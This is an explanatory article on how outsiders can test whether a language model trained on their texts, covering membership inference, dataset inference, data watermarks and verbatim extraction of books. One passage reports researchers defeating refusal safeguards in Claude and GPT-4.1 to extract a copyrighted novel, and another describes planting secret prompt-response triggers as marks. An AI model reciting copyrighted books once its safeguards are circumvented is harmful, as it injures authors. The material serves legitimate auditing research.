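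Training models on every disputed item takes a lot of compute. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version of the test that avoids this by using only models trained without the item and measuring how unusual the observed loss would be for them. In the example, a loss of 1.9 is 2.5 standard deviations below their average, and a model that had never seen the lemma would have a loss that low about 0.6% of the time.

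### What each test needs

| Test | Access to the model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, zlib, Min-K% | Token probabilities | A threshold |
| Neighbourhood | Token probabilities | Altered copies of the text |
| Reference loss | Token probabilities | A similar model that has not trained on the text |
| Likelihood ratio | Token probabilities | Dozens or hundreds of similar models |
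| Traces in internal layers | Weights | Varies with the method |
| Completion sampling | Text answers only | The opening and the real continuation |
| Shift after fine-tuning | Text answers, and permission to fine-tune | A set of texts by the claimant |

At the middle level of access, which researchers call grey-box, the tester sees the model's probabilities but not its weights. Having the weights as well may add little. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), attacks that use only a model's outputs do nearly as well as those that use its internals, because the loss is the strongest single sign of membership.

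Most people who suspect that a chatbot was trained on a particular text can see only its answers. They can give it the opening of a passage, collect many completions and count the word sequences that match the real continuation, as *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes. Outsiders also cannot realistically train reference models. *Gap-K%* (2026) points out that training them is expensive and that nobody outside the company can use the same data.

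### Results on language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of five tests on the Pythia models, which are open, have up to 12 billion weights and were trained on a public collection called the Pile. The models' developers held back part of the Pile, so the tests could be run on passages from the same sources that had and had not been in training. For the largest model, the loss test had an AUROC of 0.513 on the whole collection, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The best test, reference loss, had 0.558. No test exceeded 0.6 on any source except GitHub's computer code.

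The team attributes this partly to pretraining, which goes through an enormous collection about once, so a single passage has little effect on the model. Unseen text also overlaps with training text. In the held-back Wikipedia passages, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data, and in the GitHub code the figure was 76.9%. After small edits to a training passage, the tests classified it as unseen, often more confidently than passages that really were unseen. If a developer masked the names in Berg's chat before training, she should test the masked wording, since the tests might not detect her original.

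Some earlier studies had reported much better results, often on WikiMIA, a test set whose members are Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 and whose non-members are pages from after 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that such results mean little, using "blind" tests that never query a model. One test used only the dates mentioned in a passage. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the members, while the best published test, which did query a model, identified 43.2%. A classifier based on which words a passage contained identified 94.7%.

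Blind tests outperformed the published tests on all eight sets the team examined, including some designed to avoid the problem. One of those contained physics, mathematics and computer science papers posted in February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a conference's submission tag. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best published test identified 2.5% of the February papers, while checking for a short list of words identified 2.7%.

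In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found the same flaw by replacing WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia passages that the Pythia models had definitely not trained on. The Min-K% test still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.7, labelling the unseen older passages as training data because it had picked up the difference in period.

The likelihood ratio test, a stronger method, also had only limited success when models saw their training data once. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 of them to test each target model. When a target model made one pass through the recommended amount of data for its size, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model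 with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Repeated passes made the test more accurate, raising the AUROC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

A test with poor average accuracy can still identify a few texts reliably, so the team also looked at the 1,000 passages with the highest scores. Of these, 713 had been in the training data and 287 had not. Longer passages and those the model saw late in training were easier to detect. But the result for an individual passage often changed when the team retrained the model on the same data in a different order. A developer with a large budget could therefore run the best available test on Berg's lemma twice and get different results.

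Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on larger models in *OLMo-Detect*. They tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, covering pretraining and post-training. They matched members and non-members for vocabulary, and where possible for date and quality. They also removed non-members that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. A word-counting classifier without access to the model then did no better than guessing, so any success had to come from the model. The best AUROC was 0.68, reached by both the old zlib score and a newer test that learns from labelled examples. Two tests that question the model and read its answers averaged 0.49.

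Their results by type of data bear directly on a mathematician's chats:

| Training data | Average AUROC of the better tests |
|---|---|
| Real user chats, as example answers in fine-tuning | 0.62 |
| Real user chats, as preference pairs | 0.50 |
| Mathematics from web pages | 0.57 |
| Questions and answers from a mathematics forum | 0.61 |
| Purpose-built mathematics problems | 0.74–0.90 |

A raw chat about vortex sheets probably belongs with the first four rows. If the developer rewrote it as a problem with a worked solution, it might belong with the last, but then Berg would need the rewritten problem to run the test. Shi and colleagues found that the purpose-built problems were easier to detect, but not because the model had seen them more often. The tests worked better on models with 13 billion weights than on small ones, but there was almost no further gain at 32 billion, so they may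 not work any better on the much larger models behind chatbots.

### From a positive result to a probability

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an accusation uses one threshold, and what matters there is how many members the test catches and how many non-members it wrongly flags. The answer also depends on how likely membership was before the test. If π is that prior probability, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

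P(member | positive) = π·T / (π·T + (1 − π)·F)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidate texts was in the training data, and a test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million candidates, 1,000 were in the training data and 999,000 were not. The test flags 100 of the first group and 999 of the second. A flagged text therefore has only about a 9% chance (100 in 1,099) of having been in the training data, despite the low false positive rate.

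That false positive rate is optimistic. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, half of the passages were members, as were 713 of the 1,000 with the highest scores. A top score therefore multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5, whereas the hypothetical test above multiplies them by 100.

| Chance of membership before the test | After a positive from the hypothetical test | After a top score as in Hayes and colleagues |
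|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 71% |

The prior depends on the accounts, settings and dates, and on what the company says about sampling. If the terms allowed training and the company copies one chat in a thousand into its dataset, the prior for a single chat is about 1 in 1,000. It should be far lower for a chat from a university workspace. If an employee of the developer has said that the company used nearly every chat from that month, the prior could be above one half, and a positive result from the hypothetical test would then leave little doubt. A negative result is weak evidence at any prior, because the test misses nine out of ten texts that were in the training data. It would reduce a prior of 50% only to 47%.

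Testing many drafts also makes a false positive more likely. If Berg tests 300 drafts that the developer never used, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them comes up positive. She could then present a false positive as evidence in good faith. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weakness of membership tests partly to judging items one at a time, and proposes limiting the share of false identifications among all the items a test flags. Berg should in any case report how many drafts she tested.

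### Why nobody outside can know the false positive rate

All of these calculations need F, the false positive rate, which is the probability that the test flags Berg's lemma in a model trained without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a claimant cannot find F for a commercial model. Estimating it would require training models without the lemma and with everything else unchanged, including the remaining data, the training procedure and the number of weights. Berg doesn't know what the remaining data was, and she couldn't pay for the training if she did.

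The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model has certainly not seen and count the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give a small example of how this can mislead. Suppose that models trained without the lemma give it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, depending on chance in training, and always give other unseen texts a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would raise no false alarms on the other texts, however many the tester tried, but it would wrongly flag the lemma in half of the models trained without it. The lemma might behave like this because it follows naturally from published work, so some models come close to it without having seen it.

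Zhang and colleagues consider three ways of choosing better comparison texts. One is to use texts written after the model was trained, but these differ from earlier texts in date and topic, which is the flaw Das and colleagues exposed. A claimant can reduce the difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff, but this only covers work from those few weeks. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have last collected that kind of text well before it, in which case the "before" texts were never in the data.

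The last option is to compare the text with alternatives that its author could equally well have released, such as unused drafts. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model may assign it a higher probability even without having trained on it. Releasing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list containing Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability in their sentences, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about the character.

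They do accept a test if the author draws an item at random from N alternatives before releasing it, and the draw influences nothing else in the training data. A model trained without the item then has at most a k/N chance of ranking it among its k most familiar alternatives. Planting random marks in a document relies on this principle. They also accept long verbatim output from the model as evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

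One reply is that the developer can build the missing models. If Berg's chats were used only in fine-tuning, the developer could return to the checkpoint from before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning 19 times without them, changing the random order of the data each time. If the released model then gave her lemma a lower loss than all 19 did, the chance of that result without her chats would be 1 in 20. Reaching a false positive rate of 0.1% this way would take 999 repetitions. This answers the argument in principle, since a developer with the data can measure the false positive rate. But that developer could first search the data for the lemma, which would take a small fraction of the compute.

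The Harry Potter problem mostly doesn't apply to Berg, because she never published the lemma and nobody wrote reviews of it. This makes private chats a better case than novels. But the lemma could still have reached the model through a seminar where she presented the idea, or through a co-author who pasted the same draft into another account. Berg also typed the version she thought best instead of choosing one at random, so her unused versions are not fair comparisons.

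A third reply is that researchers can measure false positives directly on models whose training data is public. Those measurements hold for the models and texts in the study, and Shi and colleagues give reason to doubt that they transfer. When they stopped matching members with non-members, the AUROC of individual tests changed by as much as 0.42. On web mathematics, the loss test's AUROC rose by 0.29 and the zlib test's fell by 0.31, so a claimant can't predict even the direction of the error.

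A positive result can still be useful, because a regulator needs much less than proof when deciding whether to ask a developer for its records. A membership test with an uncertain error rate could help the regulator choose which of several hundred complaints to pursue first, but the regulator should not use it to decide any of them.

### Pooling many texts

A weak membership test becomes stronger when it averages over many texts, and a person who has used a chatbot for a year can supply hundreds of conversations. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests work on language models only with this kind of averaging.

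Suppose a test has an AUROC of 0.55 on single texts. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, the members' average score is about 0.18 standard deviations from the non-members', which is too small a gap to classify a single text reliably. When the tester averages over m suspect texts and m comparison texts, chance alone typically makes the two averages differ by about √(2/m) standard deviations. With 100 texts in each group that is 0.14, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.18. With 1,000 it is 0.045, and a gap of 0.18 is four times what chance would normally produce. The calculation assumes the texts are independent, but a year of chats about one problem are not independent, so Berg would need more texts than it suggests.

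Maini and colleagues turned this into a procedure called dataset inference. A claimant gives an independent arbiter a set of suspect texts and a set of private texts of the same kind that the developer can't have seen. The arbiter, who needs the model's loss values, splits each set in two, computes 52 membership scores for each text in the first parts, and fits the linear formula that best tells the two sets apart. The arbiter then applies this formula to the second parts and uses a t-test, which compares two averages, to see whether the suspect texts score differently from the private ones.

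The team tried this on Pythia models and all 20 parts of the Pile, with up to 1,000 texts from each. The t-test always gave a p-value below 0.1, and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half the parts. When the team compared two sets that the model had never trained on, the p-value stayed above 0.1 in all 20 cases. But 20 comparisons without a false alarm are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 14%, so this doesn't show that the method meets the much stricter limit on false positives that an accusation needs.

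Pooling reduces random noise but doesn't correct for bad comparison texts. With 1,000 texts, even a tiny difference in style or topic becomes statistically significant and produces a false sign of training. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts as the private set, a choice Zhang and colleagues criticise. If Berg used both a personal account and a university workspace during the same months, she could instead compare chats from the two, since the university chats should not have entered training. But she may have used one account for teaching and the other for research, in which case the chats would differ in topic. The comparison would be sound if she had tossed a coin before each chat to decide which account to use.

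The method also weakens if the developer used only some of the chats. If one chat in ten entered the dataset, the average difference shrinks to a tenth, and the number of texts needed to detect it grows a hundredfold. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), which works from text answers alone, reports that its method can fail when the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) does not need probabilities either. It fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the claimant's texts and measures how much its answers change on the rest. The change is larger if the model had already trained on them. A claimant could do this wherever a company sells fine-tuning, though the model offered for fine-tuning may not be the one that runs the chatbot.

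*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a particular person's data was in the fine-tuning set. The tester needs texts by that person, but they don't have to be the ones used in fine-tuning. For each text x, the tester computes log(p(x) / p₀(x)), where p is the probability under the fine-tuned model and p₀ the probability under the model before fine-tuning, and then averages the results. A high average means that fine-tuning made the model better at predicting this person's writing.

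| Data used in fine-tuning | "Users" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 136 senders | 0.88 |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 0.56 |

Emails were the easiest to detect because each sender contributed a large share of the data and signed with a name. On the news articles, raising the tester's sample from one text to 50 improved the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68. Even on the emails, the test identified only 4.4% of the senders at a false positive rate of 1%, so a positive result multiplies the odds that a sender's emails were in the training data by about four.

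Kandpal and colleagues derive limits on the average score that explain the pattern. Let α be the share of the fine-tuning data that one user contributed, D the distribution of that user's texts and D′ the distribution of everyone else's. If both models match their data perfectly, the fine-tuned model's distribution is αD + (1 − α)D′ and the average score lies between

log α + KL(D‖D′) and α·χ²(D‖D′)

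KL and χ² measure how different the user's writing is from everyone else's. The lower limit holds because the mixture is at least αD, and the upper limit holds because log(1 + z) is never more than z. A user who writes like everyone else scores near zero whatever their share α, but a user with a tiny share can still be detectable if their texts are unusual enough. For one user among ten million with equal shares, log α is about −16, so the lower limit guarantees a positive score only if KL exceeds about 16.

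A researcher's long chats about an unpublished problem could be distinctive enough to reveal that a model was trained on them. Repeated phrases can also make a person's writing easier to detect. Inserting the same five-token phrase into all of a news site's articles raised the test's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance level. But developers can easily weaken the signal by limiting how many texts they use from each person. For artificial users whose news articles shared a phrase, the AUROC fell from 0.77 with 100 texts per user to almost 0.5 with five.

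The test measures resemblance to a person's writing, so training on someone else's similar writing can also raise the score. If Berg opted out and her closest collaborator did not, the model may have become better at predicting vortex-sheet arguments in their shared notation, which would raise her score even though none of her chats were used.

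## Marking work in advance so its use can be detected

Berg could avoid the problem of similar writing by adding something random to her text before she shares it. Mapmakers did something like this when they drew a street that didn't exist, so that a rival's map with the same street had to be a copy. Researchers call such additions to training data canaries, copyright traps or data watermarks. A language model seldom reproduces a mark outright, so the tester usually has to check whether the model gives it a higher probability than similar marks that nobody used.

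### The rank test

Suppose Berg lists 1,000 strings, picks one with a random number generator and puts it in her draft. Somebody then computes a model's loss on all 1,000 and ranks them, lowest loss first. If her string comes third, the false positive rate is at most 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In general, if the model never trained on the draft, the chance that the inserted string ranks k or better among N strings is at most k/N.

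A model trained without the draft would rank the strings in the same order whichever one Berg had drawn, so the chance that she drew one of its top three is 3 in 1,000. The model may favour some strings for odd reasons, but the chance is the same whichever strings those are. Ordinary membership tests lack a known error rate because the texts they test weren't drawn at random.

Zhang and colleagues imagine a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The tester can rank the real number against 999 others drawn in the same way, rather than scoring all billion possibilities.

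The bound fails if other training data depends on the draw, for instance because people quote the string. BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks for language models, contains a canary string so that developers can keep its files out of training. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the string. Their developers had evidently trained them on text containing it, but web pages about the canary quote it too, so the string alone doesn't prove that they trained on the tasks. GPT-4-base also recalled large parts of the code for several tasks, which is better evidence.

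Several marks give a stronger test than one. Suppose Berg makes three separate draws, each from 1,000 strings, and the model ranks the drawn strings 40th, 90th and 120th. None of these ranks is convincing alone, since ranks at least this high would occur by chance 4%, 9% and 12% of the time. But the ranks add up to 250, and only 250 × 249 × 248 / 6, or about 2.6 million, of the billion possible sets of three ranks have a sum that low, so the chance is 0.26%. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds up ranks in this way and calculates the exact false positive rate for any number of marks.

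### Experiments with different marks

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeating a sentence within a book makes it easier to detect that a model trained on that book. The model had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Without these repeated sentences, or traps, two existing membership tests did barely better than chance at identifying which books the model had trained on (AUROC 0.51 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). The team then inserted a different machine-written trap into each of several thousand other books, between 1 and 1,000 times. Traps of 100 tokens reached an AUROC of 0.75 with 1,000 copies and 0.64 with 100, while traps of 25 tokens stayed close to chance even with 1,000 copies. Among the long, often repeated traps, those with unpredictable wording were the easiest to detect. But a thousand copies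 of a 100-token trap are as long as the average book in the experiment, so this method only suits text that readers don't see, such as a hidden element on a web page.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added the same random string to the end of many documents. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, detection improved as the number of marked documents rose to about 200, then levelled off. Longer strings were easier to detect because a model's average loss varies less from one long random string to another. When they increased the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens, with 256 marked documents, detection weakened in a model with 70 million weights but hardly changed in one with 410 million.

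Wei and colleagues also looked for accidental marks in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Its training data included web pages that quoted hashes, which look random. They could reliably detect that the model had trained on a hash if it occurred at least 90 times. Some 128-character hashes left a very strong trace after 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100. Repeating a hash within one document strengthened the trace much less than repeating it across documents.

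A mark can also be in the wording. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) use a language model to rephrase each document several times. Each version has a green-and-red-word watermark, like those in a teacher model's outputs, with its own secret key. The author publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. The tester checks whether the published versions are more predictable to the model than the private ones. The author's original can't serve as one of the versions, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable to models than human-written text, whether or not they trained on it.

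The team continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four sets of watermarked test questions, each question appearing once. The p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large without training on the questions) ranged from 0.0007 to 0.000007, while ordinary membership tests did no better than guessing. Without the watermark, the p-values were roughly 20 to 200 times larger. About 600 questions were enough for a clear result. The method also detected 500 paper abstracts and 44 blog posts. Authors who were shown 40 rephrased abstracts accepted or preferred 28 without changes. A rephrased proof would need more careful checking than an abstract. *LexiMark* (2025) changes less of the text, replacing only the least predictable words with even less predictable synonyms.

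Qu and colleagues mark code by renaming variables. For each file, the code's author lists many equally plausible names for one variable and picks one at random. The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 6 billion weights on collections averaging 12 files per project. At a false positive rate of at most 5%, their test detected over 90% of the marked projects used in training, while the best older method detected 54%.

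Another kind of mark is an invented fact. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, wrote documents about "Heritage Pie", a dish from Argentina with pheasant, okra and papaya, and compared a model's loss on these details with its loss on random alternatives. Models with 160 million weights, trained on 100 million tokens, needed 256 documents for the mark to be detectable. The team then trained OLMo-7B further on data that included 1,000 such documents, and fine-tuned it to answer questions. It gave the right details about the pie 76.5% of the time. This test required only the model's answers, not its probabilities, but the documents made up about 0.5% of the additional training data, a far larger share than one person could contribute to a commercial model.

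*Winter Soldier* by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) needs a much smaller share of marked text. The marked text teaches a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the text. Marking under 0.005% of the tokens gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, but in a collection of a trillion tokens, 0.005% is 50 million. *SLIM* (2026) is meant for a single author whose work is a tiny share of the data and who can see only the model's text answers. The author plants several variants of a passage, and the tester checks whether the model's continuations are unstable at that point.

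Text marks work poorly in reinforcement learning, which rarely teaches a model to reproduce text. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) marks the ratings given to a model's answers instead. An auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and gives higher ratings to answers with an odd feature, such as a particular sequence of emojis. If the company trains on the ratings together with the documents, the model should become slightly more likely to produce that feature when the marker is present. In simulated training runs with 1% of the examples marked, the test detected 67% of the runs that had used the documents, at a false positive rate of 10%. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that the company trained on the documents by less than seven. The method tests whether a company trains on uploaded documents, but can't identify which ones.

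### What a developer's pipeline does to a mark

| Step | Random string | Repeated sentence | Choice of wording or notation | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Short strings survive | Partly removed | Survives | Survives |
| Filter aimed at marks | Removed | Removed | Probably survives | Survives |
| Masking of personal details | Probably removed | Survives | Survives | May lose a name |
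| Rewriting by a model | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost | May survive |
| No access to probabilities | Needs the model to recite it | Needs the model to recite it | Usually fails | Can work through questions |

Cui and colleagues tried several filters on 10 million tokens of marked data. One was a common kind of deduplication that deletes passages of about 50 tokens or more that recur across documents. It removed roughly half of the repeated 100-token sentences and missed random strings of ten characters. A random string of 80 tokens, the length Wei and colleagues used in their larger experiments, would be long enough for this filter to match. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps whose copies differ slightly, so that exact matching misses them.

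Ordinary quality filters seem to be less of a threat to marks. Meeus and colleagues found that neither rule-based filters nor filters for unpredictable text affected their traps. A developer that looks for marks, however, can find some of them. Cui and colleagues showed that random strings and repeated sentences are easy to separate from normal text by the frequency and loss of short word sequences, but invented facts are not.

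Random strings in chats are especially likely to be lost in de-identification, because they look like passwords or access keys, which masking programs try to remove. Rewriting does more damage than de-identification to any mark in the wording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares several marks and finds that those based on a document's topic survive paraphrase best but are the easiest to notice.

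Fine-tuning on chats adds another difficulty, because developers often train the model to predict only the chatbot's answers, with the user's messages as context. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses canaries to study how this affects memorisation. If Berg's mark appears only in her own messages, the model isn't trained to predict it. If the chatbot repeats the mark, the model can copy it from her message, so the loss on the mark is already low and training changes the model little.

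Many chatbots don't show probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Google's APIs report them for some models, though companies can withdraw this access. To score 1,000 alternatives, a tester also needs probabilities for text they supply, not only for text the model writes. Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order a developer to provide the scores. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) presents a method that needs only a model's answers and has a guaranteed false positive rate. It was tested on data used in fine-tuning.

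### A procedure for unpublished work

Masking may remove random strings, and invented facts could mislead Berg's co-authors, so she should instead randomise choices that her proof leaves open. Suppose it uses a cutoff function that equals 1 near the vortex core and 0 beyond some radius, and any radius above 1 and up to 2 works. For each chat, she can pick the radius at random from the 1,000 values between 1.001 and 2.000 in steps of 0.001. She can also pick letters at random for six of her symbols, from ten candidates each, and use them throughout the project. There are a million possible combinations, and the one she draws will appear many times. A rewriting model might keep both marks, or it might replace the radius with 2 and change the letters.

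Each radius appears in only one chat, so its trace would be very weak, but the ranks can be summed across chats. For 300 chats from which the model has learned nothing, the average rank should be about 500, and the sum of the ranks has a standard deviation of 5,000. If training lowered the average rank to 450, the sum would be three standard deviations below its expected value, which happens by chance about once in 800 tests. If the developer used only one chat in ten, the average would fall to about 495, and the test would almost certainly miss the training.

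Before the first chat, Berg should write a file with the alternatives, the scoring method, the false positive rate she will accept and a long secret key. She then has a notary or timestamping service date the file's hash, which proves that the file existed by that date without disclosing it. The draw should depend on something she can't control, such as the next national lottery result. Otherwise, a sceptic could say that she had tried several radii on an existing model and picked one it already favoured. Hashing the key with the lottery numbers and the chat's number gives each chat a value that she couldn't have chosen and nobody else can predict.

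Berg should export her chats regularly and record the account and training setting for each. She needs to draw separate marks for her university account, the drafts she sends to co-authors and any paper she publishes. Then, if a co-author pastes a draft into another chatbot, the mark from the drafts will show up in the test, not the one from her chats.

Later, she can ask the developer for the loss of a named checkpoint on every version of each marked passage, in random order and without saying which versions are real. Scoring these 300,000 short passages is far less work than retraining a model. Models probably assign lower loss to round numbers, which makes a radius like 1.374 harder to detect. She can correct for this by subtracting the loss of an older model, and the k/N bound still holds as long as she fixes the scoring method in advance. The same test on a model whose training data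 was fixed before her first chat should rank the real versions at random. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the draw or the scoring.

If the developer refuses, Berg can ask the chatbot many times to state the construction and count how often it gives each radius, but one person's chats will usually leave too weak a trace for this test to detect. She must use an account without her history or saved notes, because the chatbot could read the mark in either. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gives the same warning about its own canary, a string of 28 random characters. The string would almost certainly not appear by chance in a trillion random characters, but a model that outputs it may have received it in a prompt.

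Qu and colleagues compare a positive result to a DNA match, but as with any membership test, the probability that the model was trained on the work also depends on how likely that was before the test. A test that detects 30% of real cases with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to only 23%.

A convincing positive result would show that information from the marked chats had reached the model's training, directly or through synthetic data. It wouldn't show that the developer used her unmarked chats or broke its terms, or that the model learned the lemma. A negative result would mean little unless the developer planted marks of its own in the same kind of data and reported how many the test found.

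It is too late for Buckmaster and Alpöge to mark their drafts, but their Codex sessions may contain accidental marks. Git, a program for tracking versions of files, labels every saved change with a 40-character hash. If the pair used Git and never published the hashes, OpenAI could rank its model's loss on each hash among its losses on random strings of the same length. The BLOOM results suggest that hashes this short need to appear about a hundred times in the training data to be detected, and masking may have removed them. Finding no trace would therefore be very weak evidence that the sessions weren't used.

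## Using reproduced text as evidence

Marks only help someone who added them in advance, but models sometimes reproduce unmarked text. If a chatbot wrote out a page of Berg's unpublished draft, she could show that page to anyone without first explaining a statistical test. Zhang and colleagues reject most membership tests as proof but accept long verbatim output.

Extraction means getting a model to output a passage from its training data. Memorisation is a broader term. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as memorised if somebody can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way, for instance through its probabilities. Extraction proves memorisation, since a passage that isn't in the model's context can only have come from its weights. Memorisation proves that the model trained on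 the passage, because a model can't memorise a text it never trained on.

### The chance of a coincidence

Suppose a chatbot writes 50 tokens of Berg's draft, about 38 words, without an error. A model that never trained on the draft would have to choose the right token 50 times in a row. If it gave each right token a probability of one half, the chance of the whole passage would be

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

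or about one in 1.1 quadrillion. The calculation doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, because each probability already takes the preceding words into account. Repeated attempts hardly matter at this scale. Somebody who prompted the model 250 million times would still have only one chance in 4.5 million of getting the passage by luck.

The result depends heavily on the assumed probability of one half per token. If the model gave each right token a probability of 0.9, the chance of a coincidental 50-token match would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A passage would then need about 330 tokens to be as convincing as 50 tokens at one half. Proofs are full of predictable phrases, so Berg's best evidence would be a passage with many arbitrary choices, such as a remark on why her first attempt failed.

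Text that exists in several places is also weaker evidence. Cooper and colleagues tested whether Phi 4, a Microsoft model that hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce four short passages, including one from the King James Bible and a quotation from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had almost certainly learned these from other sources. The team also tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from a copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage came close to the team's threshold for extraction. A reproduced passage therefore shows that the model trained on some copy of the words, but not which copy.

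A reproduction may not be evidence of training if the text was already in the model's context. A user who pastes in an article and asks for corrections gets most of the article back, and a chatbot with web search can copy from a page it has just opened. Supplying the opening of a passage doesn't weaken the evidence, as long as the continuation isn't also in the context. In the tests on books published after training, a real opening of up to 800 tokens didn't produce the next 50 tokens.

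If Berg wants to try this, she should use an account without history or saved notes, turn off web search, and give the chatbot only the opening of each passage. She should run the same prompts on passages she has never typed into any chatbot, and record every attempt. The account should also be one whose content the company doesn't train on, because her prompts reveal part of the draft and could otherwise be used to train the next model.

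### What researchers have recovered from books

In copyright lawsuits, authors call a model a copying machine, and developers call it a collection of statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues tested both of these simple accounts on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which Meta had trained its Llama models. They picked 100 of the books at random and selected the other 100 deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

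The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would write exactly the next 50 by multiplying the token probabilities. They counted a probability of 0.1% or more as extraction, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

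Coverage varied widely between books. At a threshold of 1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was 90.9% for the first Harry Potter book and 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*. Coverage also differed between developers' models. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama's coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1%, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba reached 3.9% and 5.8%.

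High coverage doesn't mean that a user could read the book from the model, since the test supplies half of each passage and a 0.1% probability of producing the rest means about a thousand attempts. For Harry Potter, however, the team got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the whole book from the first few words, adding only the chapter headings. The output scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

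Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with commercial chatbots' models, which show users no probabilities and have safeguards against reciting books. In August and September 2025 they gave four models the opening of a book, asked for the continuation, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words that appeared in the book's order. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

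| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch, in words | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied when asked directly. Claude and GPT-4.1 at first refused, so the researchers got their figures by deliberately defeating the safeguards, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and usually reported the most successful run. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a more intensive attempt recovered more.

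Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books, most of which Cooper's team had already found to be heavily memorised, but most attempts recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude reproduced four books almost completely, two of them still in copyright. As a control, the team included a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

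### How often users see copied text

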